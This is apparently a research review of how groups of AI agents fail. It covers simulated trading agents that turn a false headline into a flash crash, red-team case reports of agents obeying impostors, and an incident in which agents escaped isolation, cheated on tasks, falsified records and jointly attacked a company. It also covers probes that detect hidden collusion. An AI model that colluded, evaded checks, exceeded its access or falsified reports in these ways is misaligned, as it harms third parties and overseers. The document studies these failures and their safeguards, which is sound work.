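Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5%. The false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model was used. An attacker who had bet on a falling price could profit from this without breaking into any agent.

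The second and third columns don't require an attacker. Luna's agents made no difference in those columns because they ignored prices. DeepSeek's agents sold as the price fell, which lowered it further and led more of them to sell.

The researchers predicted a group failure by combining tests of single agents with the rules of a market. The headline case required only those tests, the number of agents and the market rules. To predict the deeper crash, they also needed the models' responses to falling prices. Both forecasts apply to a simulated market, and no one has tested them in a real one.

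### Testing the assumptions

An agent in a live market might not follow its measured probabilities. Wang and Saxena tested this by having Luna make each agent's decisions in the ten minutes after the headline, using more than 10,000 separate calls. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in 5 of 5 runs with 400, the same as with the measured probabilities.

This is encouraging but covers only the easier prediction. Luna does not trade on price changes alone, so feedback through the price matters least for it. A live run with DeepSeek in the 2010-sized crash would have been a much harder test, because each decision would depend on how earlier decisions had changed the price.

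Another limitation is that the measurements use only nine answers per market state, which is too few to make a forecast close to a threshold. When the researchers resampled those answers, 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the large crash to between 15.8% and 18.1%. But the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 40% to 100%, and for 800 Gemini agents it ranged from 0% to 100%.

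Whether the headline causes a crash depends heavily on timing. In the main set-up, every agent decides once in the same four-minute cycle, though at different moments within it. When each agent instead had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. Splitting each sale into smaller orders also raised the number of agents needed for a crash, but did not eliminate crashes. Real agents do not all decide on the same cycle, so the figure of 400 agents should not be taken literally.

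"2010-sized" describes only the percentage fall. The simulated market is about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock, where selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes moves the price by 2.6%. The seller in 2010 was selling $4.1 billion of the most heavily traded American contract of its kind. Slides that the SEC (2010) prepared for a meeting with the CFTC show the Dow Jones index down 9.16% near its low, but that is measured from the previous day's close, so it includes losses from before the sudden plunge. The simulated market falls the whole 9.2% within minutes.

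The number of agents needed to cause a crash grew roughly in proportion to market depth. A market five times as deep crashed in every run with 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison assumes that those accounts all hold the same stock, follow one model's decisions and sell everything at once without their owners' approval.

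Other assumptions make the simulation milder than a real crash. Its value traders never panic and the stock's true value is never in doubt, so the price always has a level to return to, whereas in the 2010 crash most waiting buy orders disappeared. With half as many value traders, the price drop after the large shock reached 18.4% without any agents and 31.6% with 400 DeepSeek agents.

Tests on past events can also mislead because a model may remember the events. The researchers replayed four real hoaxes, including a 2013 message about an attack on the White House, posted from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account. When the message named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies named the hack or called the message a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%. The 28% figure apparently reflected Gemini's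 memory of the 2013 hoax and would be a poor guide to how it handles a new one.

### Limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena then added three safeguards. The first, a *fast path*, freezes all new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without querying the model. The second caps each agent's holding and stops it from trading once it has lost 3%. The third lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the results for 400 DeepSeek agents.

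| Safeguard | False headline | Smaller sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss and holding limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path and limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Together, the fast path and the limits eliminated the headline crash and the agents' contribution to the other two crashes. The models were the same throughout, so these qualify as interaction failures.

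Checking sources did not help with the price shocks, because the agents were reacting to prices. The simulation may also understate how easily a hoax can pass such a check. The four hoaxes reached the public through a news agency's hacked account, accounts with false verification marks and a press-release service, so a check on the source's name would probably have accepted all of them.

A loss limit that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss was safe. With a conventional stop-loss, which sells the shares at that point, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed other agents to a 3% loss, which triggered more sales. The stop-loss looks more prudent to the owner of a single account, and a test on that account alone would probably support that view.

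Faster decisions did not help either. When DeepSeek's agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the large crash deepened to 35.9% because they sold sooner as prices fell. The researchers conclude that the rule-based halt, not the model, needs to be fast.

Even in an hour with no shock, the fast path safeguard halted 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times on average because their own buying and selling moved the price enough to trigger it. Loosening the trigger reduced the average to 1.5.

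American stock exchanges already pause trading in a share if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average. In the simulation, the false headline never triggered this pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' sales arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

The headline crash requires many agents to be wrong at the same time. One possible reason is that they share a model. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 trading designs, 12 of which were reported to use a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The released software has since switched to newer models and lets users choose among several, so how many agents share a model today is unknown.

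Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Simulated agents split equally among the three models deepened the 2010-sized crash to 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because Luna's agents stayed out of it. But 200 mixed agents still crashed the market after the headline in 92% of runs, because all three models sell on that headline.

Changing the agents' instructions also gave mixed results. The researchers gave each agent one of five investor personas, including a buy-and-hold saver and a day trader. The headline then crashed the market in only 4% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents, but still did so in every run with 400. Luna's agents, however, included momentum traders, who sell when prices fall. Luna had been harmless in price shocks, but with personas, 400 of its agents deepened the large crash to 12.7%.

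Meng and Chen's model shows why numbers do not cure shared error. Each AI investor in it receives a signal

signal = truth + ρ × (shared noise) + √(1 − ρ²) × (own noise)

where ρ runs from 0, for fully independent errors, to 1, for identical ones. Averaging over many investors cancels their own noise and leaves the shared noise untouched. Meng and Chen set ρ at about 0.6 for today's market, but this comes from calibrated simulations and not from observing what AI investors trade.

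A study of forecasting agents in a prediction market, which Wang and Saxena cite, gives a more direct idea of the size of the problem. Ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for *n* forecasters whose errors all have correlation *r* is

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With n = 10, a value of 1.4 implies r of about 0.68. At that correlation, a thousand such forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

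Wang and Saxena also summarise research that found correlated errors across different language models, and similar stock predictions from eight of them. In a simulated market studied by Ross and colleagues, language model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced a stock together, and the more capable models acted more alike. This fits the earlier finding that stronger models follow majorities in larger groups, although the mechanism is different, because traders who read the same commentary can err together without seeing one another. If better models also converge on the same reading of a false report, each new generation could do better when tested alone and still leave the market with fewer independent opinions.

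### Warnings in 2026

According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned publicly in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to the chair of the SEC about AI agents on registered brokerages, including questions about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior". A survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer found that 72% of American banks lacked a way to shut down an AI model quickly or a procedure for reporting its failures.

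Regulators already require some safeguards for older trading programs. In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset limits on credit or capital, and the SEC fined Knight Capital under this rule. The European Union requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. None of the 15 designs describes a way to halt trading that works without the model, and none of the seven with released code enforces a loss limit outside the model. The designs are research prototypes that cannot place real orders, so anyone who connects one to a brokerage account would have to add both safeguards.

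Limits on each account would have prevented much of the loss at Knight Capital, where one firm's orders were plainly abnormal. They are less suited to preventing the simulated headline crash, because an order to sell 300 shares that the customer already owns would pass almost any check on credit or capital. A few hundred such orders within four minutes were enough to cause that crash.

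## Reports from agents running on live systems

When a failure occurs on a live system, where agents have real accounts and can receive messages from strangers, researchers can only reconstruct the events from the records and publish a case report. They cannot rerun the failure with a safeguard added or a model replaced, as Wang and Saxena could with their simulated market.

A case report can show that a failure is possible, and often which message led to which action, but not how common the failure is. It seldom shows whether the same agents would have failed alone or if they had been connected differently.

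### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that twenty AI researchers tried to make misbehave over two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), an email account, notes that carried over between conversations, and access to Discord, a chat service. It could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Each had an owner with administrative control, but other people could also send it requests. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, while Doug and Mira ran Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

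The researchers wanted to find out what could go wrong, and one example of a failure is enough to show that it can happen. Readers can't work out failure rates from the paper because the researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt to cause a failure. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before they found a way that worked.

By a rough count, eight of the eleven main cases could have happened with only one agent. In one, a researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so after asking for confirmation it wiped its whole local email set-up. The owner had to reinstall the set-up, and the password was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger a Social Security number from an email, but handed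 over the full email, which contained the number.

These failures happened because the agents misjudged who was entitled to what and had permissions that made their bad decisions harmful. A researcher could have found them by sending the same requests to an agent working alone.

A researcher posing as the owner of an agent called Ash told it that a (fictitious) man was planning to harm people, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and several recipients soon wrote to ask about the message. Although the accusation spread widely, Ash's mistake was believing that the researcher was its owner.

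### Exchanges between the agents

In one test, a non-owner told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. Neither agent ended the exchange, which lasted at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens. The agents went on to design a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

This was an interaction failure, since either agent alone would have had nothing to answer. It was easy to foresee because neither instruction included a stopping point. A peer-response test could have shown whether an agent would eventually stop replying anyway.

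Shapira and colleagues designed this test after an earlier incident that they had misread. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

In another test, Flux mistook its own earlier posts in a shared channel for messages from a second copy of itself, and began publishing its source code so that the two could compare. Ash identified the mistake but did not intervene, and Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes. Because Flux was confused by its own messages, an agent alone in a channel might make the same mistake, although the researchers call this failure unique to communication between agents.

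Harmful instructions also passed between agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one of these, Ash emailed Flux to try to make it shut down. Ash also sent the link to Jarvis without being told to.

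Ash's original mistake, accepting rules from a document that a stranger could change, involved only one agent. Ash then shared the document with a second agent, Jarvis. Shapira and colleagues argue that this extended the attacker's control to Jarvis, but the evidence shows only that Ash shared the link, not that Jarvis obeyed the document. A peer-response test could measure the risk by repeatedly sending Jarvis the link with Ash's explanation and counting how often it followed the rules.

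In a separate case, an agent decoded a disguised message that would have told other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address, recognised its purpose, and refused to publish it. Agents may be better at stopping instructions that look like an attack than ones that look like community rules, but two cases are too few to tell.

### When two agents agree

Two agents, Doug and Mira, each received an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both rightly dismissed the email as a trick. But they confirmed this by asking Andy on Discord, which could not have exposed an impostor, who would also have claimed to be Andy. One agent praised the other for also catching the trick, calling it "good redundancy".

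The two agents ran the same model and trusted the same account, so their agreement added very little evidence. Each seems to have relied on the flawed check independently, and testing either agent alone would probably have revealed the problem. The second agent may have made the first more confident, but the researchers had no single-agent run for comparison.

The same pair also gave the best example of interaction helping. A researcher separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When both later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to learn how their systems were organised. Mira accepted the warning, asked Andy for guidance and said it would stop complying.

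Mira changed its position after hearing from a peer, as agents do in the conformity experiments, but Doug's report that it had received the same request gave Mira new evidence. Although both agents ran the same model, testing Doug alone on that request would have given the wrong prediction for Mira.

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, and intended each to work alone. Some agents left isolation, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

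*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main source on how the agents cooperated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It also set the period they could study, supplied the records and could redact any nonpublic information. It allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They say they have noted any other removals that were important to their conclusions. They also admit that while drafting they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their claims.

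The records consist of the messages on the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which cover a little over 90% of the activity there. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Almost all the transcripts came from agents that had used the board, so the report has no comparison group of agents that never found it.

No one could read all this in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators warn that this may have made the cooperation look more impressive than it was. They also could not rule out that Sol misled them, since copies of Sol had taken part in the incident. The number of messages is therefore much more reliable evidence than the explanations of why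 agents acted as they did.

### How findings spread

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were accidentally made impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents given an impossible task often looked for a way to cheat. The main board began on 8 July, when one of these agents posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000 of the messages that the investigators could classify from the whole period, and asked questions or made requests in 19,000. The messages were so terse that an outsider could barely follow them, but other agents often understood them at once. The investigators suggest that the agents could do this because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

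Sharing lets every agent in a large group use a discovery that only one of them makes. Suppose that each agent has a one in a thousand chance of making a particular discovery. Among 1,200 isolated agents, about one would make it. If the agents share a board, there is a 70% chance that at least one makes the discovery (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰), and then all of them can use it. A hundred tests of agents working alone would miss it about 90% of the time. Hundreds of agents may have been able to cooperate here partly because the group needed only one success. Pairs of coding agents in CooperBench did much worse, but they had to write two features that worked together.

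A discovery could also change what most of the agents worked on. Early on 11 July, one agent found something useful for the attack, and a second agent confirmed it and posted its own version. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%, as hundreds dropped other projects.

Errors spread the same way. Many of the agents' joint projects aimed to get around a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI never set up. The agents had inferred its existence from the published paper about ExploitGym, and the board's founder passed this belief on to the agent that took over its work. In another case, an agent wrongly predicted when a wave of technical resets would arrive, and others rushed their plans to finish before then. Other agents corrected some mistakes, including an earlier prediction about the resets that they quickly disproved.

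New habits spread more slowly. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one too, apparently independently, because the main list had become too crowded. A third appeared about eight hours after that, and within minutes another agent looked at it and decided to copy the idea.

### How the agents divided the work

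The agent that founded the board was running out of its computing budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and much more of its budget left. The founder sent its notes to this successor, which then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Those agents often delegated parts of the work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received a task that originated with the successor.

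The agents developed rules for shared resources, such as naming an owner and letting others halt or veto actions. Once, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked that agent. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead. Some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

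### Persuasion and refusal

Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that tried them. The successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another told it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already spoiled and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent mentioned fairness and the value to the group in its reasoning, and appears to have run the experiment, though the investigators did not confirm this.

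Most agents that joined the attack apparently did not need this kind of pressure. The investigators had an analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the system that scored the tasks | 97 |
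| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or they were dividing it up | 25 |
| To help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

Seeing other agents take part may still have influenced agents to join the attack. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

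At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it should email a real researcher to request access to data. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first obeyed. But overall, the investigators found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to tell. Mira, by contrast, could ask Andy for guidance in a channel he was in.

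### What earlier tests had shown

Lone agents were already known to cheat. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2020 collection by Krakovna and others of cases in which agents met the literal terms of an objective but violated its intent. Wijk and colleagues link to a May 2026 METR report that found agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. In the July transcripts, too, agents often began trying to cheat before they encountered other agents. Testing a single agent on an impossible task would probably have revealed this tendency.

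About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of what OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model", a research model that it did not intend to release. The rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally restrict its use for hacking. Earlier findings about other models might not apply to the internal one, and outsiders are unlikely to have tested it before July. The investigators could not test it either, because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident.

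Agents had cheated when working alone, but solo tests could not have shown that they would recruit strangers, divide up a project or give up their own chance of success for the group. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers, but the investigators did not look into it.

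The best warnings came from earlier groups of agents. Several researchers said that the models involved had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. A transcript from 26 June shows agents with different tasks helping one another on an earlier board. OpenAI's security work erased that board's messages on 6 July, and the company restarted its experiments the next day. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again. Because the cooperation reappeared so soon after the restart, it was probably not a freak event, and a trial run of the whole group might well have revealed it.

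A peer-response test might also have worked. A researcher could give one agent an impossible task, show it saved messages from the June board, and count how often it replied or accepted an assignment. This would measure how readily agents join in, but not how much they can achieve together.

The investigators believe the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But the investigators ran no comparison, and the group did not find the general method of cheating it was looking for during the period they studied. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same tasks to the same number of agents, with and without a way to communicate, in an environment where the agents could do no harm.

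## What has been found by reading the networks of individual agents

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on what the agents wrote, and the agents had falsified some of it. Someone with access to a model's parameters can also examine its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes. Researchers have used activations to look for secret collusion, in which some agents work together towards an outcome their operator did not approve and hide this from observers.

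### How a probe scores an agent and a group

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. At each word and each layer of the network, a language model's state is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers collect these lists from agents that they know to be colluding and from agents that they know to be honest. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the weighting of the numbers that best separates the two sets. A new agent's score is the weighted sum

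score = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + ... + dₙaₙ

where the a's are its activations and the d's are the weights. If there were only two numbers, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with activations of 1 and 2 would score 2.2, and an agent with activations of 1 and −1 would score −0.2.

To judge a whole group, a researcher has to reduce the agents' scores to one number. Suppose four agents score 2.2, 1.9, 0.1 and −0.2. One option is to take the highest score, 2.2. Another is to take the gap between the average of the top two and the average of the bottom two, which is 2.05 − (−0.05) = 2.10. If only one agent stands out, with scores of 2.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the highest score is still 2.2 but the gap falls to 1.20. The gap is therefore suited to finding pairs, while the highest score can reveal a single suspicious agent.

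### Near-perfect detection of colluders

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested both rules and three other methods on a benchmark called NARCBench. In each of its 50 main scenarios, a committee of four agents running Qwen3-32B discussed a question and voted between two options. In one version, two of the agents had secret instructions to push for a particular outcome and could plan in a private channel. In the other, all four had the same honest instructions. The researchers trained the probe on scenarios from 16 subject areas, such as medicine and finance, and tested it on a seventeenth, repeating this for each area.

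They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. They also tested the methods, without retraining the probe, on six other kinds of task, including code review and stock manipulation. They did the same with a blackjack game in which one agent told its partner the card count in a code hidden in casual conversation.

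| Method | Committees | Six other tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Gap between top two and bottom two | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Classifier trained on how the scores are spread | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Classifier trained on all four agents' full activations | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Similarity between agents' activations (no probe) | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

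In the blackjack game, a language model that read the conversation flagged about as many honest games as colluding ones, so the activations held information that this reader could not get from the text.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be of little use in practice. In a later version of the paper, which covers four models, Rose and colleagues set the threshold to allow one false alarm per hundred honest groups. At that threshold, the best method caught only 38% of the colluding groups that ran Llama 3.1 70B on the six other tasks.

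Rose and colleagues also noted a weakness in the comparison. Every colluder had been told to collude, and no honest agent had. They left out four scenarios in which the colluders did not follow through, so nearly all the instructed agents in the training data had acted on the instruction. A probe could therefore do very well on this data by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent had decided. As a control, they suggested an agent that knows about the scheme but is told not to take part, which they left for future work.

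### Agents that refused to collude

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, ran a control of this kind. Their committees had three to eight agents, mostly running Qwen3-14B, and the number of colluders ranged from one to all but one of the agents. Some agents received the colluders' instruction word for word, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along with it. These agents almost always refused in the private channel.

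Mohsin and Rahman retrained the probe on their own data, following Rose and colleagues' published recipe. Its AUROC for telling colluders from refusers was 0.46, no better than chance. They also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of agents with no extra instruction.

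A test without refusers is also easier than it looks. A simple classifier with no access to the model separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.883, using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. Its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was only 0.542.

The researchers then trained a stronger probe, whose examples of honesty included refusers, agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons, and agents that openly stated a preference. This probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly. At one false alarm per hundred honest groups, it caught 86% of attempts at collusion before the committee voted. In 57% of all attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for the target option by then, so someone reading the public discussion would have seen almost no evidence of collusion.

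But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence, which the probe could have been detecting. To check, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the input, reran the same public messages through the model and scored the new activations. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. With a code-review task and two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may have come from giving the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on.

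For a third probe, Mohsin and Rahman invited agents to collude and told them that the choice was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. The researchers trained the probe to separate the refusers from the agents that had clearly joined, so it could not rely on the instruction to tell them apart.

| Agents compared | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
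| Colluders and refusers, full input | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents with a free choice: those who joined and those who refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The 0.73 suggests that the activations contain some trace of the agent's decision. But once the instruction is gone, the agents differ only in what they wrote, so some of that trace may also be visible in the text. The probe was a weak alarm. At one false alarm per hundred honest groups, its best version caught 45% of attempts, and it was most often wrong about agents that were coordinating honestly. Adding more examples of agents that joined did not help.

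### A goal in the weights

An operator can find a collusive instruction by reading the agent's prompt. A goal trained into the model is harder to find, but the probes did better at finding such goals than the results with refusers would suggest. Mohsin and Rahman retrained some copies of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and other copies on honest coordinators' replies. They then put the copies in committees on ten new scenarios and gave every agent the same honest prompt. In a trial, the copies trained on colluders' replies voted for the target option 96% of the time, while the other copies and the original model never did.

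The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from the honest copies with an AUROC of 0.995, or 0.991 when the researchers used only messages written before any of the agents had publicly argued for the target. The alarm threshold did not transfer. It flagged every group that contained the hidden goal, but also 21% of the groups with honest copies and 28% of those with the original model.

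Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that the probe may also have been responding to some trace that the style of the colluders' replies left in the weights. They cite earlier work by Boxo and colleagues, in which probes did little better than chance (0.50 to 0.57) on a behaviour trained into the weights. Those probes had learned from more general examples, which made the task harder.

The probe scores one agent at a time, but the researchers recorded each agent's activations during a discussion, when its input already included its peers' messages. The results are therefore not predictions from agents in isolation. To get closer to a prediction, the researchers could replay saved discussions to a single agent before it joined a group, as in a peer-response test, and apply the probe to its activations.

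### Failures without a hidden goal

All these probes depend on at least one agent having a goal that honest agents lack, but many interaction failures involve no such agent. The agent that read "10.5K units" as 105K believed its figure, and so did the agent that ordered the materials. A seller that matches a rival's higher price "to stay competitive" may have no plan to fix prices. A probe for collusion should correctly score these agents as honest. Examining the first agent's network might still reveal the cause of the misreading, but not whether the next agent would catch it.

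An experiment by Shi and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether there is a goal to find. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug stopped them from sending each other enough text for a proper check. Sometimes they accepted the work anyway, without being told to. Rose and colleagues recreated this set-up and found that at least one agent accepted work it could not properly check in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of their five methods did no better than chance at detecting these rounds, and the best scored 0.73. On the episodes that Shi and colleagues released, Mohsin and Rahman's probe also did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89.

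Mohsin and Rahman say that the agents colluded openly in their messages. But when Rose and colleagues had a language model read the agents' justifications and later reflections, it found explicit reasoning about collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Both could be right, since they examined different texts. Rose and colleagues do not know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgment. If it was poor judgment, a probe would have had no secret goal to detect.

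### Conformity and deference

Conformity is an intermediate case, because an agent may yield to a majority without having a hidden goal, but how readily it yields depends on its network. The most direct test of whether a group's behavior can be predicted from its members' networks would be to find what determines how readily each agent yields and use that to forecast what the group does. Neither collusion study attempts this, though both offer methods that could help.

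Rose and colleagues came closest in the blackjack game, where they compared how two kinds of agent processed the same message. The probe gave the partner who knew the code an average score of +0.29 while it read the message, and the honest players −1.41. This shows that an agent's activations can reflect how it interprets a peer's message. However, the partner also had the code and the instruction to cheat in its input, so the comparison has the same weakness as the committee test, and it covers only 39 hands.

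A test of conformity could avoid that weakness by copying the free-choice design. A researcher would repeatedly show an agent the same saved messages from peers who disagree with its answer. The agent would switch its answer in some runs and keep it in others. Because the messages don't change, a probe that separates the two sets of runs can't be detecting the messages. A similar test of deference could use a confident superior's claim, and a test of role-keeping could use messages that tempt an agent to take over a colleague's job.

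A probe could find such a signal even if the model doesn't use it. Mohsin and Rahman tested this for collusion by erasing the probe's direction, the pattern of activations that raises its score, while the colluders were writing. This cut the colluders' success rate from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction left it at 43%. Strengthening the pattern in refusers did not make them collude, so it seems to contribute to collusion but not to be enough to cause it.

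The same experiment on conformity would give a prediction that researchers could test by running a group of the altered agents. If erasing a direction lowered an agent's majority force, b, from 2 to 0.5, the curve that De Marzo and colleagues measured predicts that a large group of these agents would drift back to an even split instead of settling with 98% on one side.

A peer-response test can measure b without weight-level analysis, but only for the kinds of message it includes. Weight-level analysis would add something if its findings also held for untested messages. The evidence from collusion is mixed. Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between the committee and code-review tasks without retraining it, and it still ranked colluding groups above honest ones almost perfectly (0.994 in one direction and 0.966 in the other). But a threshold set to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% and 4.0%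 on the new tasks. A good ranking would be enough to tell which of two models conforms more, but forecasting a group near its tipping point would require an accurate value of b, which these results give less reason to expect.

### Whether separate explanations can account for a failed run

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* argues more generally against explaining failures one component at a time. In its example, an agent misperceives something at one step. The error limits its reasoning two steps later, affects which tool it chooses two steps after that, and causes an action to fail seven steps after the original mistake. Each step may look reasonable given the one before.

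The paper also argues that the explanations are hard to combine because they measure different things, such as which parts of an image mattered, which words got the most attention, or which tools the agent called. SHAP, a common method, credits each part of a system by comparing results with and without it, across every combination of the other parts. This makes little sense for a pipeline, because removing an earlier part can leave the planner with no input, and then it can't do anything useful.

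The best reply is that the explanations can be linked in order, so nobody has to add them up. Each step's output becomes part of a later step's input. If an explanation of the failed action identifies the message that led to it, the next step is to explain why an earlier agent wrote that message, and so on back to the start. In the school's lunch order, explaining each agent's arithmetic in sequence accounts for all forty surplus lunches. Linking the explanations requires a record of what passed between the agents, which separate explanations lack but a trace usually provides. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* itself calls for methods that trace causes across steps, so the disagreement may be mostly about whether such tracing counts as explaining the components.

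Many earlier messages may have influenced a failed step, and it is hard to tell which ones mattered. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in groups of neural networks that learn by trial and error to earn rewards, often as a team. These agents are not language models, and they respond to one another's movements instead of written messages. The researchers forced one agent to take bad actions and then tried to identify it. They used a game in which three or five agents spread out to cover landmarks, and a StarCraft II battle with three agents.

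Their method begins by checking each agent separately. Let J(o) be a cost that is low when the agent, given its observation o, is confident in the action it currently prefers. For a small change η in the observation, the method calculates

remainder = J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o) · η]

where ∇J(o) is the slope of J, so the part in square brackets is a straight-line forecast of the new cost. A large remainder means that the agent is in a fragile state, where a slight change in what it sees could abruptly change what it does. The method flags an agent when its remainder goes well outside the range seen in normal runs, and the first agent flagged becomes the suspect.

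The method identified the right agent in 84.0% to 99.1% of runs, depending on the game and training method. Some errors occurred because a sensitive teammate became unstable before the agent that had gone wrong. In one run with five agents, the researchers interfered with agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the method flagged agent 1 first, at step 7, so relying only on the agents' separate warning signs would have meant blaming the wrong one.

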